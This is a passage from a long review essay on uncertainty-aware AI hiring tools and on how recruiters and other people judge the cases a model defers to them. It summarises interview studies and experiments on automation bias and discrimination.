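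The rank sets also overlap heavily. A typical mean entropy is 3.2, which, if the logarithm is natural, corresponds to a candidate being equally likely to hold any of about 24 ranks. Nair and colleagues describe most candidates as indistinguishable, with the strongest forming clusters at the top. But mean entropy is a poor predictor of how many names the two lists share. It is lowest for the clinical content builder role, where the lists share only 11 names, and fairly high for the office administrator role, where they share 24.

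### Fragile scores or harsh masking

Nair and colleagues think these results support their case for caution. If hiding a few details changes most of the names on a shortlist, then a candidate's place on it may depend more on chance than on merit. The radio officer's rejection and many of the invitations would then be partly due to luck.

The results could also come from the masking. A pharmacist's licence is the reason to interview her, so a model should rank her lower when it is missing. Suppose she comes first when the model has her licence and 600th when it doesn't, and the program hides it in 10% of the copies. Her expected rank is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 600 = 60.9, which puts her below someone who comes 60th every time, even though she comes first in nine copies out of ten. A list by expected rank favours people whose files show their suitability in several ways over those with one decisive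 qualification. The size of this effect depends on how much the program hides, which Nair and colleagues don't report.

The simulation may add some uncertainty. The program alters each candidate's file separately, so in a given round it may compare one person's full file with another's censored one. Suppose one pharmacist scores 90 with a licence showing and 50 with it hidden, while another scores 85 and 45. The first scores higher when both licences are showing or both are hidden. But if the program hides each licence half the time, independently, the second scores higher in a quarter of the rounds. Hiding the same features for everyone in a round would remove this effect.

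Outcomes would help to decide between the two explanations, but Nair and colleagues acknowledge that they have none, because of the selective-labels problem. Even without outcomes, the developers could hide fewer features and see how quickly the overlap between the two lists grows. If the lists still shared only 13 names when the program hid one minor detail per file, the platform's scores would be fragile. The developers could also change details that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of a job title, and count how many names on the shortlist change. Even if the scores proved fragile, that wouldn't mean the new shortlist was better than the old one, because both come from the same model.

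Nair and colleagues used simulated data, for which they could set the true ranking, to test whether expected rank improves a shortlist. Over 30 trials, they drew each candidate's score from a bell curve around its true value and compared the resulting ranking with the true one. As they added noise, the ranking from a single set of scores moved further from the true ranking, while the ranking by expected rank, or average place, stayed much closer to it.

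Averaging should have this effect. If each score is off by about 10 points at random, the average of 25 such scores is off by about 2. This helps in hiring only if the platform's errors are also random, so that a candidate's scores scatter around her true suitability. But all the altered copies of a file go to the same model. If it scores seafarers 30 points too low, it will probably score most of the copies too low as well, and averaging can't remove an error they share. Nair and colleagues mention unconventional backgrounds, the prestige of institutions and the way people describe their expertise as sources of noise. The first two seem more likely to push the same people's scores in the same direction every time.

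### The focus group

Nair and colleagues also presented the prototype to 30 recruiters, HR professionals and policy makers at a half-day workshop. The group discussed the recruitment problems the charts revealed, how to solve them, and what they liked and disliked about the approach. Nobody used the tool to choose between candidates, so the workshop provides opinions about the design but no evidence of how the tool affects decisions.

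The participants were receptive to the main idea, but one objected to the second table, which lists candidates with uncertain predictions separately. This might lead recruiters to attribute the model's uncertainty to the candidates. A recruiter who saw the radio officer in that table could think something was wrong with her application.

Nair and colleagues suggest merging the two tables. This would remove the stigma, but recruiters would no longer know which files need a closer look. Another solution is to give the reason for the doubt, which the masking can often reveal. With a note that the radio officer's score jumps when the program hides her employment gap, the recruiter would know what to check and see more clearly that the doubt is about the score.

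Other comments concerned things that the prototype can't measure. The recruiters said they constantly revise what they are looking for, going back to managers to clarify what a job requires and refining the criteria as they talk to candidates. A rank set is based on a fixed job description, so it leaves out any doubt about what the employer wants. If the manager decides halfway through hiring that experience with night shifts matters more than a degree, every rank set is out of date.

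They also talked about "reading between the lines" of a CV. For example, someone who describes their work in terms of targets and results may be a structured thinker, which an automated parser will probably miss. Much of the discussion was about soft skills. Specialists from the platform pointed out that people mention these only when they have them. Nobody writes that they are bad at working in a team, so recruiters can't tell much from a CV that doesn't mention teamwork. Masking can't help here because the program can hide only information it has recorded.

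The participants thought recruiters would need training to use the tool. They also stressed that recruiters have little time for detailed reviews, and the prototype adds the work of interpreting probabilities. Nair and colleagues planned user studies to test whether this extra mental effort would lead recruiters to trust the results, but none appears to have come out since.

### How recruiters use rankings

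Interviews with recruiters who use other tools give some idea of what might happen. For *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice*, Li, Lassiter and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 recruiters and HR professionals in 2020. About half of the interviews dealt mainly with software that finds potential candidates, and the rest with software that assesses them. One manager who used an assessment tool said that the predicted score was probably its most important output because he used it to decide which of 41 candidates to look at first. He set his threshold based on how many files he had and how the scores were distributed, so that the tool would still save him time. An analyst at another firm said that the lowest-scoring candidates were rarely reviewed. The more people a firm was hiring, the less its recruiters were involved in judging candidates.

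Recruiters who work down a list until they run out of time may never open a second table of uncertain candidates. Mixing some of these candidates into the main list would work better for them, even if it has drawbacks for recruiters who read everything.

Not everyone in the study trusted the rankings. One recruiter of technical staff avoided the automatic matches when she could, because she had often done well with people who met only 75% or 80% of the requirements on paper. She searched by hand and kept her criteria loose, even though this meant reading further down the results. She also complained that websites were removing the manual search options she relied on. A control that brings up more unusual candidates would restore some of what recruiters like her lost with those options.

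Her experience also shows where masking could help. When she searched for people with experience in Python, a programming language, the software gave her a "great match" who had used it only as one of several scripting languages. Hiding that one word would probably have made his score drop sharply. The pharmacist's score would also drop sharply without her licence, and the program cannot tell a decisive qualification from a stray keyword. Such cases are worth passing to a recruiter, who can tell the difference in seconds by reading the two files.

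Another recruiter in the study liked such software enough to pay for it himself. He trained it by marking the profiles he preferred, and after he had approved several people from Google, it showed him only people from Google. He had no precise way to correct this. A tool that lets recruiters adjust the share of unusual candidates might have reduced the problem, provided it didn't also learn from his choices.

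### The judgement that replaces the score

A recruiter who looks beyond the ranking needs another basis for choosing. For *How Process Experts Enable and Constrain Fairness in AI-Driven Hiring*, Fernandez Cruz (2024) interviewed 42 recruiters in the United States in 2020 and 2021 about how they found people to invite to apply. This happens before screening, but the recruiters used similar tools and faced similar pressure to fill jobs quickly. Most combined the software's results with their own sense of who would fit.

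That sense sometimes came from details with little bearing on the work. Recruiters estimated people's ages from their graduation years and looked for "polish" in their profile photos. One would not send her best candidate to a conservative law firm because the candidate's profile had a banner supporting Black Lives Matter. Another said a manager had indirectly asked for only Asian candidates for posts in Asia. Six of the 42 recruiters kept strictly to the listed requirements, some because they knew too little about the employer to do anything else.

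Human judgement could help or harm the radio officer. A recruiter who knows that a logistics team needs someone calm under pressure might value her years at sea more than the model does. Another might decide that a former sailor in her forties won't fit in with a young office. If the system only sends her file to "a recruiter", the outcome depends on who opens it.

Recruiters' incentives may also count against a candidate the model is unsure about. One recruiter whom Fernandez Cruz interviewed said that if a client disliked someone she had put forward, "that reflects back on me". Nobody complains to recruiters about the good candidates they leave out. A label showing that the model is unsure marks the candidate as a risk to the recruiter's reputation, which gives the recruiter a reason to pass the candidate over even if she understands that the doubt is about the model.

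Managers have a similar reason for caution. *Study finds fairness concerns in AI hiring are often reframed as risks* (King's Business School, 2026) describes research on how 41 technology experts, HR professionals, AI companies and advisers talk about bias. The research found that HR leaders and AI companies can treat fairness as a legal and reputational risk to manage. A firm that does this may prefer a single score because it looks easier to defend than a range of ranks.

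### Generative AI and unchecked filters

Recruiters' tools have changed a great deal since those interviews. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States between September and December 2025, all of whom had used generative AI in hiring. Most felt that they made the decisions themselves. But one said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of candidates whom an AI agent had approved, and another saw no need to double-check the candidates her filter had removed, which means she would not find out if it had rejected the wrong person.

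These recruiters also said that candidates now use AI to apply for jobs they aren't suited to and to tailor their CVs to job descriptions. If many CVs repeat the wording of the same advertisement, their scores will probably bunch together, and small changes will then move people a long way up or down the ranking. The rank sets would widen for nearly everyone, and the second table would be less useful for finding people with unusual careers.

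Some recruiters have become suspicious of very close matches. One called bold keywords in a CV a "yellow flag", a possible sign that a bot had written it. Sargeant and colleagues proposed a yellow flag for uncertain predictions, and recruiters who already use the phrase this way might easily take it as a warning about the candidate. Several recruiters said they now relied more on gut instinct and "vibe checks" because they no longer trusted what people wrote.

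Generative AI can also affect the human review. Surati and colleagues describe recruiters who used it to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, and to summarise interviews for hiring managers. One said that managers very rarely went back to the transcripts. If a recruiter reads only a summary of the radio officer's application, and the summary leaves out her years at sea, the recruiter can't correct the model's mistake.

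All three interview studies have small samples and depend on what recruiters say about their own work. Surati and colleagues contacted 560 people through LinkedIn to get 19 of their 22 interviews, and people who agree to talk about AI may not be typical. The lack of checking is still a strong finding, because the participants had good reason to present themselves as careful.

Li and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy, similar to the random choice described earlier, of having someone evaluate a random sample of the candidates below the threshold. If 950 candidates were rejected, reading 20 of their files at five minutes each would take an hour and forty minutes. The radio officer's file would have only about a 2% chance of being among them, but she wouldn't be labelled doubtful, and the employer would begin to learn how often its filter rejects someone a recruiter would have interviewed.

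## Experiments on how people decide deferred cases

A recruiter who opens a deferred file knows that a model has deferred it. Simulated tests assume that this knowledge doesn't affect the recruiter's judgement. Researchers in other fields have tested whether it changes how real people judge deferred cases, which included wildlife photographs, hospital patients and factual statements. None of these experiments involved job candidates.

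### Four messages about the same photographs

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten such photographs contain no animal, because heat or wind can set off the camera, so a model filters out the empty ones. The system deferred about 1% of photographs to people, who would need at most 3 hours a month to check them, compared with about 302 hours without the model.

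In the experiment, 198 people recruited online each judged whether 80 deferred photographs contained an animal. With each photograph, they saw a note that the model had deferred, the model's prediction ("animal" or "no animal"), both, or neither. Everyone saw 20 photographs in each of these four conditions, assigned at random. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right about exactly half of them. The table gives the share of correct answers. Bondi and colleagues report the two figures on the left, and the two on the right are calculated from their averages.

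| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

People did best when they were told that the model had deferred but not what it had predicted. On average, a note saying that the model had deferred raised accuracy by 3 points, and showing the prediction lowered it by 2.4. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the note made people expect a hard photograph and concentrate more, but they didn't measure how long anyone looked. The note also appeared on only half of the photographs, which made those stand out. In a working system, the model has deferred every file the reviewer sees, so the note would appear on all of them and may soon stop prompting extra care.

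Showing the prediction did harm because the model's mistakes overlapped with people's. With no message, people agreed with the model 70% of the time on photographs it got right, but only 45% of the time on those it got wrong. Wrong predictions could therefore change more people's answers than correct ones could. Showing the prediction without mentioning the deferral raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. People also followed the model more when they were less confident in their own answer.

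If these two figures held for other mixes of photographs, showing the prediction would help overall only when the model was right more than about 63% of the time, since 0.63 × 5.1 is about 0.37 × 8.7. Across all the photographs the system deferred, not just the 80 in the experiment, the model was right 58% of the time. On the same assumption, showing its prediction for all of them would have caused a net loss of less than one point.

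Telling people that the model had deferred also seems to have made them less likely to be misled by its wrong predictions. On photographs that the model got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Those who also knew that the model had deferred were right about half the time. An employer that shows the model's score for a deferred candidate should at least say that the model was unsure.

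Bondi and colleagues don't expect the same pattern with other data or more expert reviewers. Two specialists who work with the Serengeti photographs took the same test. Both did better when they knew about the deferral, but the four messages affected them in slightly different ways.

### Clinicians and a partly silent model

A study of hospital clinicians found a drawback that can be missed when only overall accuracy is measured. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or none. Clinicians made a separate decision about each condition because each has its own standard treatment. At least four physicians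 had reviewed each patient's records to establish the correct diagnoses.

Every clinician first treated three patients without any AI. For the next six, a model gave a score from 0 to 100 for each condition, and three of these patients had at least one score that was probably wrong. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw all the scores. The others saw the words "the model defers to you" in place of the doubtful scores, but still saw the rest. Before they could continue, these clinicians had to confirm that when the model deferred, it might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition.

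The table shows the treatment decisions for the conditions with doubtful scores.

| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Doubtful score shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Doubtful score withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Seeing the wrong scores lowered accuracy by 12 points, a clear case of automation bias. Withholding them recovered 5 of those points, and the remaining gap between 55% and 62% could be chance. Withholding the scores also eliminated the extra unneeded treatments, but it did not reduce the extra missed ones. Clinicians still missed 42% of the needed treatments, compared with 31% on their own, a statistically significant increase.

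The finding about missed treatments calls for some caution. The team had registered the accuracy of diagnoses, not treatments, as its main outcome. Diagnostic accuracy was 63% without AI and 53% with the wrong scores, and it recovered almost fully, to 62%, when the scores were withheld. Clinicians missed 46% of diagnoses after a deferral and 39% on their own, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The cases without AI also always came first, so any comparison with them also compares earlier cases with later ones. The comparison between the two randomised groups, which doesn't have this problem, shows fewer unneeded treatments when the model deferred but no fewer missed treatments.

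Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing score for a condition to mean that the patient didn't have it, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean this. The scores still on the screen may also have drawn attention to the other two conditions. The experiment can't separate these explanations from the effect of telling clinicians that scores were withheld, because every group that had scores withheld was told.

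Clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their practice missed 43% of needed treatments after a deferral, compared with 30% on their own. Those who had used one missed 37% after a deferral and 35% on their own. This suggests that experience with these tools might solve the problem, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference reliably. Missed treatments increased by about as much among physicians as among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter medical training.

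Clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 with no AI). This fits the idea that people take a deferral as a sign of difficulty. This belief may have made people in the Serengeti experiment look more carefully, but made the clinicians more reluctant to act.

### What a real deferral rule would withhold

Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, which no hospital or employer could do. They withheld all of the model's errors and added a few correct predictions to make the rule less perfect. Only about one in ten of the 28 withheld predictions was correct. They did this to study how clinicians respond to a deferral separately from how well a system chooses what to defer. But the gain from 50% to 55% therefore comes from a rule that identifies the model's errors almost perfectly.

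A real rule would also withhold many correct predictions. On the other 107 predictions, of which 91% were right, seeing the model's scores raised clinicians' accuracy from 76% to 81%. Suppose that withholding these predictions would return clinicians to 76%. Withholding would then lower accuracy by 5 points on predictions that are mostly right and raise it by 5 points on those that are mostly wrong, so it would improve overall accuracy only if more than about half of the withheld predictions were wrong. A calibrated model that chooses the likelier of two answers is wrong at most half the time at any level of confidence, so its deferrals would at best leave accuracy unchanged.

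This is only a rough guide, because the two sets of predictions concern different conditions and patients, and a correct but uncertain prediction may help less than a correct and confident one. The case for hiding predictions is stronger in the Serengeti figures, where hiding them helps once the model is wrong more than 37% of the time.

### Measuring where people beat the model

Deferral rules usually take the reviewer's accuracy from old records. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky instead measure how accurate people are after seeing the AI's assessment, and base the rule on that. Their participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. The language model GPT-4o, which had no internet access, supplied a probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had calibrated against known answers.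 Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of a larger prize, and learned the correct answer after each statement.

The method depends on V(x), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing the AI's probability x. The researchers estimated V(x) by having 1,501 people each judge 30 statements with the AI's probability on the screen. For every value of x, they fitted a straight line to the results at nearby values, giving the nearest the most weight, and used the line's height at x as the estimate.

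When the AI gives a probability of x, its accuracy is the larger of x and 1 − x. The AI should decide where this is above V(x), and a person should decide where it is below. When the AI gave a probability of 0.50, it was no better than a coin toss, but people were right 62% of the time. When it was confident, people did worse than if they had copied it. The two curves cross at 0.33 and 0.69, so the best rule sends people the statements in between and lets the AI decide the rest. With GPT-4o, this sends people about 45% of statements. Chow's rule also defers a middle band, but the limits here depend on how accurate people were with the AI's help.

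Agarwal and colleagues also used V(x) to predict how other designs would perform, assuming that people's accuracy depends only on the probability implied by what they see. Someone who doesn't see the AI's figure for each statement, but knows that 57% of the deferred statements are true, should be right V(0.57) = 64% of the time. They then tested five designs on 2,000 new people, who each judged 40 statements. The table also includes the accuracy of the AI alone.

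| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | Only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three levels of probability | 72.5% |
| The AI decides everything | | 73.3% |
| The AI decides confident cases, people the rest | Only the share of true statements among deferred cases | 74.7% |
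| The AI decides confident cases, people the rest | The AI's probability | 74.9% |

All the predictions were within 1.6 points of these results. The largest error was for people who decided everything without the AI's figures. They did better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people.

Dividing the work between people and the AI improved accuracy by 1.6 points over the AI alone. Showing people the AI's probability for each deferred statement added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. The probabilities helped little because people's accuracy was nearly the same at all values between 0.33 and 0.69. They would help more if accuracy rose sharply on both sides of 0.50. For example, if half of the deferred statements had a probability of 0.35 and half 0.65, people might be right 67% of the time at either value but 62% at 0.50. People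 who saw the probability for each statement would then be right 67% of the time, compared with 62% for those who knew only the average of 0.50.

Seeing the AI's prediction also did little to reduce people's effort on uncertain statements. It cut the time they spent by about 7 seconds when the AI's probability was above 0.75, but by only about 1 second when it was between 0.25 and 0.75. People's main weakness was overconfidence in their own information. Of the statements that participants in the first stage called definitely true, 16% were false, and of those they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would add 1.7 points to people's accuracy, while correcting their neglect of the AI's information would add 0.1. An earlier study of professional radiologists found the reverse, so recruiters could resemble either group.

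Agarwal and colleagues also calculated the effect of deferring to people with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026. With web search, Sol classified 86.4% of statements correctly on its own. The best rule would still send people 13.9% of statements, but this would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. The calculation reuses the curve measured in 2024 and assumes that people would do as well on Sol's uncertain statements as on GPT-4o's. That seems generous, since a statement that is too hard for a strong model with web access will probably also be too hard for many people who look it up on Google. As models improve, the cases left for people may be the ones that nobody can decide well.

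### Whether to show the prediction

Bondi and colleagues favor hiding the prediction on deferred cases, while Agarwal and colleagues favor showing it. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because showing the prediction made almost no difference in Agarwal and colleagues' study. Three differences in the studies' designs probably explain the remaining disagreement.

The first is how useful the predictions were. The model in the Serengeti experiment was right about exactly half of the photographs, so its predictions contained no useful information and could only distract people. On the statements that GPT-4o deferred, the answer it gave a higher probability was right between 50% and 69% of the time.

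The form of the prediction also matters. A label such as "No animal present" doesn't show whether the model is almost certain or close to guessing. Someone who sees a probability of 0.52 knows to rely on their own judgement, but if they see 0.68, they know the AI's prediction favours one answer.

Finally, a prediction is more useful to someone who has separate evidence to weigh it against. The Serengeti participants had only the same photograph as the model, and they tended to make mistakes on the same photographs as it did. The fact-checkers could look things up, and reported using outside sources for more than 60% of statements. Their own assessments were only weakly correlated with GPT-4o's (0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones).

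### Who should choose the cases

In all these experiments a system chose which cases people would decide. People can instead choose which cases to keep and which to give to the AI. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) tested both arrangements in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, using classification tasks and an AI that was better at them than the participants. People and the AI together did better than the AI alone only when the AI chose which cases to delegate.

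Their 2019 working paper also reports that the AI gained even from people who performed poorly. Suppose an AI is right about 90 of 100 cases, but only 5 of the 10 it is least sure of. A person who gets 6 of those 10 right isn't very good, but still raises the total to 91. If the person instead keeps the 50 cases that look easy and gets 45 of them right, where the AI would have got 49, the total drops to 86.

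The participants delegated badly because they struggled to judge what they were good at, especially when an image was hard. Distrust of the AI was not the cause. The working paper reports that they seemed to appreciate its help and tried hard to follow a strategy they had been given. The same problem could affect the hiring prototype, in which recruiters decide how many uncertain candidates to look at and can switch the feature off. Recruiters who feel sure about judging seafarers may be the least likely to ask for help with one.

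In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) report an experiment in which an AI delegated work to people. Delegation improved the 196 participants' performance and their satisfaction with the task, whether or not they knew about it. The researchers attribute this to greater self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do the task. If they are right, a handover needn't demoralise the reviewer, and an employer might get much of the benefit without announcing the delegation. This is compatible with the Serengeti result, because delegation can help people who don't know about it and a well-chosen message can help them further.

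### What would carry over to a recruiter

These experiments suggest that recruiters' past decisions are a poor guide to how they would decide deferred files. The Serengeti participants were more accurate when they knew the classifier had deferred, but clinicians who were shown a deferral missed more treatments than they had on their own. An employer can't assume either effect without testing its own recruiters.

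Whether to show recruiters the model's score depends on what other information they have. A recruiter who reads only the CV that the model has read is in much the same position as the Serengeti participants. If the radio officer's file is marked "predicted unsuitable", the label will most influence recruiters who know least about ships. A recruiter who can phone a former captain or set the scheduling exercise is closer to the fact-checkers, and a calibrated score of 0.41 would probably neither harm nor help her decision much. Hiding the score therefore seems the safer default.

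The clinical result is the more worrying one for candidates. Clinicians tended not to treat when they were in doubt, and recruiters in doubt can choose not to invite. In the invented pool of 1,000 candidates, the model left 239 suitable people to recruiters. If recruiters wrongly turned down 31% of them, the rate at which clinicians working alone withheld needed treatments, 74 would lose out. At 42%, the clinicians' rate after a deferral, 100 would. No experiment has shown that recruiters respond as the clinicians did, and a system that gives one overall score has no other scores to draw attention away from a missing one. The comparison is closer for a platform that rates skills, education and experience separately. If it shows a middling score for education and defers on experience, a recruiter may take the blank to mean that the radio officer has no experience.

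Recruiters also have different incentives from the fact-checkers, who earned the same for correctly identifying true and false statements and found out after each one whether they were right. Recruiters seldom learn that a candidate they turned down was good, so they have more reason to be cautious and less chance to find out when caution was a mistake. Inviting one candidate also often leaves one place fewer for the others, whereas participants in the experiments could judge each photograph or statement correctly without using up a place.

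None of these experiments tested a message that explains why the model deferred, such as "the model has seen only two careers like this one". Such a message might keep recruiters from holding the model's uncertainty against the candidate.

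## Experiments with people choosing job candidates

When a hiring model defers to a recruiter, the recruiter's errors and prejudices replace the model's. Experiments can measure people's errors and prejudices by asking them to choose candidates with and without recommendations, but this requires a task with a right answer, which hiring rarely has. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper, points out that without an agreed fair outcome it is hard to say when a machine has influenced a reviewer too much. Most experimenters therefore asked people to judge something the experimenters could check, such as a candidate's occupation or skill at arithmetic.

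### Four biographies out of eight

In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022), Peng, Nushi and colleagues recruited online workers in the United States in 2019. In each task, workers saw eight short professional biographies, without names or job titles, and had to pick the four that belonged to people in a given occupation, such as surgeons. The other four came from an occupation that models often confused with it, such as physicians. Each set of four had two women and two men.

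Some participants worked alone. Others saw recommendations from a neural network, a simpler model that adds up a weight for each word in the text, or a coin toss. The screen looked the same for all three and showed no explanation or confidence level.

The table averages the results over six occupations. Its last two columns cover only the biographies that the source of the recommendations got wrong. In those columns, the figures for people working alone are calculated from the published accuracy and agreement rates.

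| Source of recommendations | Its own accuracy | Accuracy of people who saw them | Share of its mistakes that people made alone | Share they made after seeing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.5% | | |
| Coin toss | 50.2% | 56.5% | 43% | 62% |
| Neural network | 85.2% | 65.7% | 45% | 62% |
| Word-based model | 82.8% | 71.5% | 46% | 76% |

Both models helped people, but people would have done much better by copying every recommendation. People also often followed the coin tosses. From a baseline of about 57%, their accuracy rose to 75% where the coin was right and fell to 38% where it was wrong, so overall accuracy barely changed.

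People were also more likely to repeat the word-based model's mistakes than the network's. Peng and colleagues suggest that people trust a word-based model more because it is easier to understand. They didn't test this, and participants couldn't see how either model worked. The fourth column shows that people working alone made about the same share of each model's mistakes, which is evidence against the rival explanation that they were already inclined to make the word-based model's mistakes.

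The next table shows how gender affected the choices. Each figure is the share of women in the occupation whom people or models correctly picked, minus the same share for men, in percentage points. A positive figure means the choices favoured women, and a dagger marks a statistically significant gap.

| Occupation | People alone | Word-based model alone | People with that model | Network alone | People with the network |
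|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | −2 | −6 | −3 | −4 | −3 |
| Paralegal | +9† | +23† | +15† | +11† | +3 |
| Physician | −2 | +5 | +6 | +9† | 0 |
| Surgeon | −6 | −16† | −16† | −7† | −3 |
| Professor | +2 | −6 | −3 | −4 | −3 |
| Teacher | +10† | +4 | +7 | +3 | +2 |

People working alone favoured women as paralegals and teachers. With the word-based model, they favoured women as paralegals and men as surgeons, as the model did. They showed no significant gender gap in any occupation when they used the network. Peng and colleagues explain this partly by calling the network unbiased, but their figures mark three of its gender gaps as significant.

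For surgeons, the evidence that bias passed from the word-based model to people is weaker than it looks. People who saw coin tosses also favoured male surgeons, by 13 points, even though the coin tosses had no significant gap. The tests also compare each gap with zero, not with the other gaps, so some differences between columns may be noise.

With that caution, the table roughly shows how withholding recommendations would change the gaps. If an employer stopped showing people the word-based model's recommendations, the gap would shrink from 15 points to 9 for paralegals and from 16 to 6 for surgeons. For teachers it would grow from 7 to 10, because the model was less biased than the people. Withholding the network's recommendations would bring back both of the significant gaps that people had on their own.

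The participants were online workers, though, and recognising a surgeon's biography is much easier to define than recognising a good surgeon. A recruiter who reads the radio officer's file knows what her job was, but has the harder task of judging how useful that experience would be to a logistics firm.

### Recruiters with a fair and a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half of them in human resources and half in banking (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The HR professionals chose whom to hire, and the bankers chose whom to lend to.

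The candidates came from a group of 528 members of the public who, in an earlier stage, had added up as many short sums as they could in five minutes. Each HR professional saw 12 pairs of these people and picked one from each pair, knowing only their gender, age, nationality, education, income and a score for motivation and self-confidence. The HR professional could earn more if the chosen candidate had done more sums.

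A third of the participants had no AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the second kind that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The table gives the results for hiring alone.

| | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
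|---|---|---|---|
| Number of HR professionals | 235 | 235 | 236 |
| Average sums done by the candidates they chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Average sums done by the candidates the AI recommended | | 61.2 | 64.8 |

The average candidate did 61 sums, so recruiters would have done about as well by choosing at random, with or without either AI. A recruiter who followed the discriminatory AI would have gained about five sums per candidate, worth 84 cents, and one who followed the fair AI would have gained about one, worth 22 cents. These estimates may be too high, because the models were trained on the same 528 people.

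The researchers expected people to follow the fair AI more than the discriminatory one, but they followed both equally. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a short summary of the study, takes this as a sign that human oversight cannot prevent discrimination on its own. That is reasonable, but people often didn't follow either AI's recommendations. When the AI rated one candidate two grades above the other, its strongest recommendation, people chose that candidate only about 55% of the time across hiring and banking combined. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), concludes that the participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

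Participants did not describe their own behaviour accurately. HR professionals said they relied on the AI more than bankers did, but across the whole sample, people who reported relying on it were no more likely to follow it. Participants also rated the discriminatory AI just as fair as the other one, despite the warning. So an employer can't find out how a model affects its recruiters by asking them.

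### The biases recruiters brought with them

Before choosing, participants said which kinds of candidate they preferred. HR professionals leaned towards men and younger people, but when they chose without AI, they favoured women, Germans and younger candidates. Across both sectors, participants choosing between an otherwise similar man and woman picked the woman about 54% of the time. They were also about 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose a candidate from the other country.

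The report contradicts itself on how the discriminatory AI affected this preference for women. According to its executive summary, the AI introduced a bias against women, but the detailed results describe a smaller bias against men. The participants' gender helps explain the difference. With the discriminatory AI, male participants went from favouring women to favouring men, while the effect on female participants was weaker. The findings on nationality are more consistent, and show that the discriminatory AI made participants less likely to choose Italians.

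The fair AI removed the overall gender gap, but German participants who used it were still less likely to choose Italians. A recommendation that ignores nationality does not stop the person reading it from considering nationality.

A fair model could even make such a person's discrimination more effective. Gaudeul and colleagues illustrate this with an argument from the economist T. A. Khan. Suppose a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, and the recruiter hires the man unless the woman seems at least 2 points better. If an accurate AI shows the recruiter both figures, the man gets the job. Without the AI, the recruiter has to guess, and might rate her at 8 and him at 5 and so hire her.

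The experiment found no sign of this. People's stated preferences affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one. But people largely ignored the AI, so it is unlikely to have improved their judgement. The argument may still apply to recruiters who trust their tools more.

The researchers interviewed 13 participants afterwards. The interviewees generally put their employer's interests ahead of challenging its norms, and they believed they were better than AI at judging individual cases and "soft" qualities. They also wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. The experiment gave them little chance to use the skills they claimed, because they could infer nothing more from six coarse facts, and adding up numbers is a small part of most jobs. Someone who could read the radio officer's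 full CV and make phone calls might do much better than chance.

### When people follow the machine

In other experiments, people followed recommendations much more readily. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025) studied how biased language-model recommendations affect people screening candidates. According to *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on the leanings of language models, people in that study who had a race-biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. People without AI chose candidates from different groups at equal rates.

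The 90% is a maximum, not an average, but it is still much higher than 55%. The design of the Joint Research Centre's experiment may explain some of the difference. Its participants had just stated their own preferences and seen them in a table, which may have encouraged them to stick to those preferences. They had also read an explicit description of how the AI treated gender and nationality. Recruiters who use a commercial product seldom get such an exercise or description.

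Withholding a race-biased recommendation may not be enough to make hiring fair. People chose evenly without it, but equal rates across a whole sample don't mean that each person is fair. If half of the recruiters prefer one group and the other half prefer another, the average is even, but each candidate's outcome depends on which recruiter reviews the application. The Joint Research Centre found something similar with nationality, as Germans and Italians each said they preferred candidates of their own nationality.

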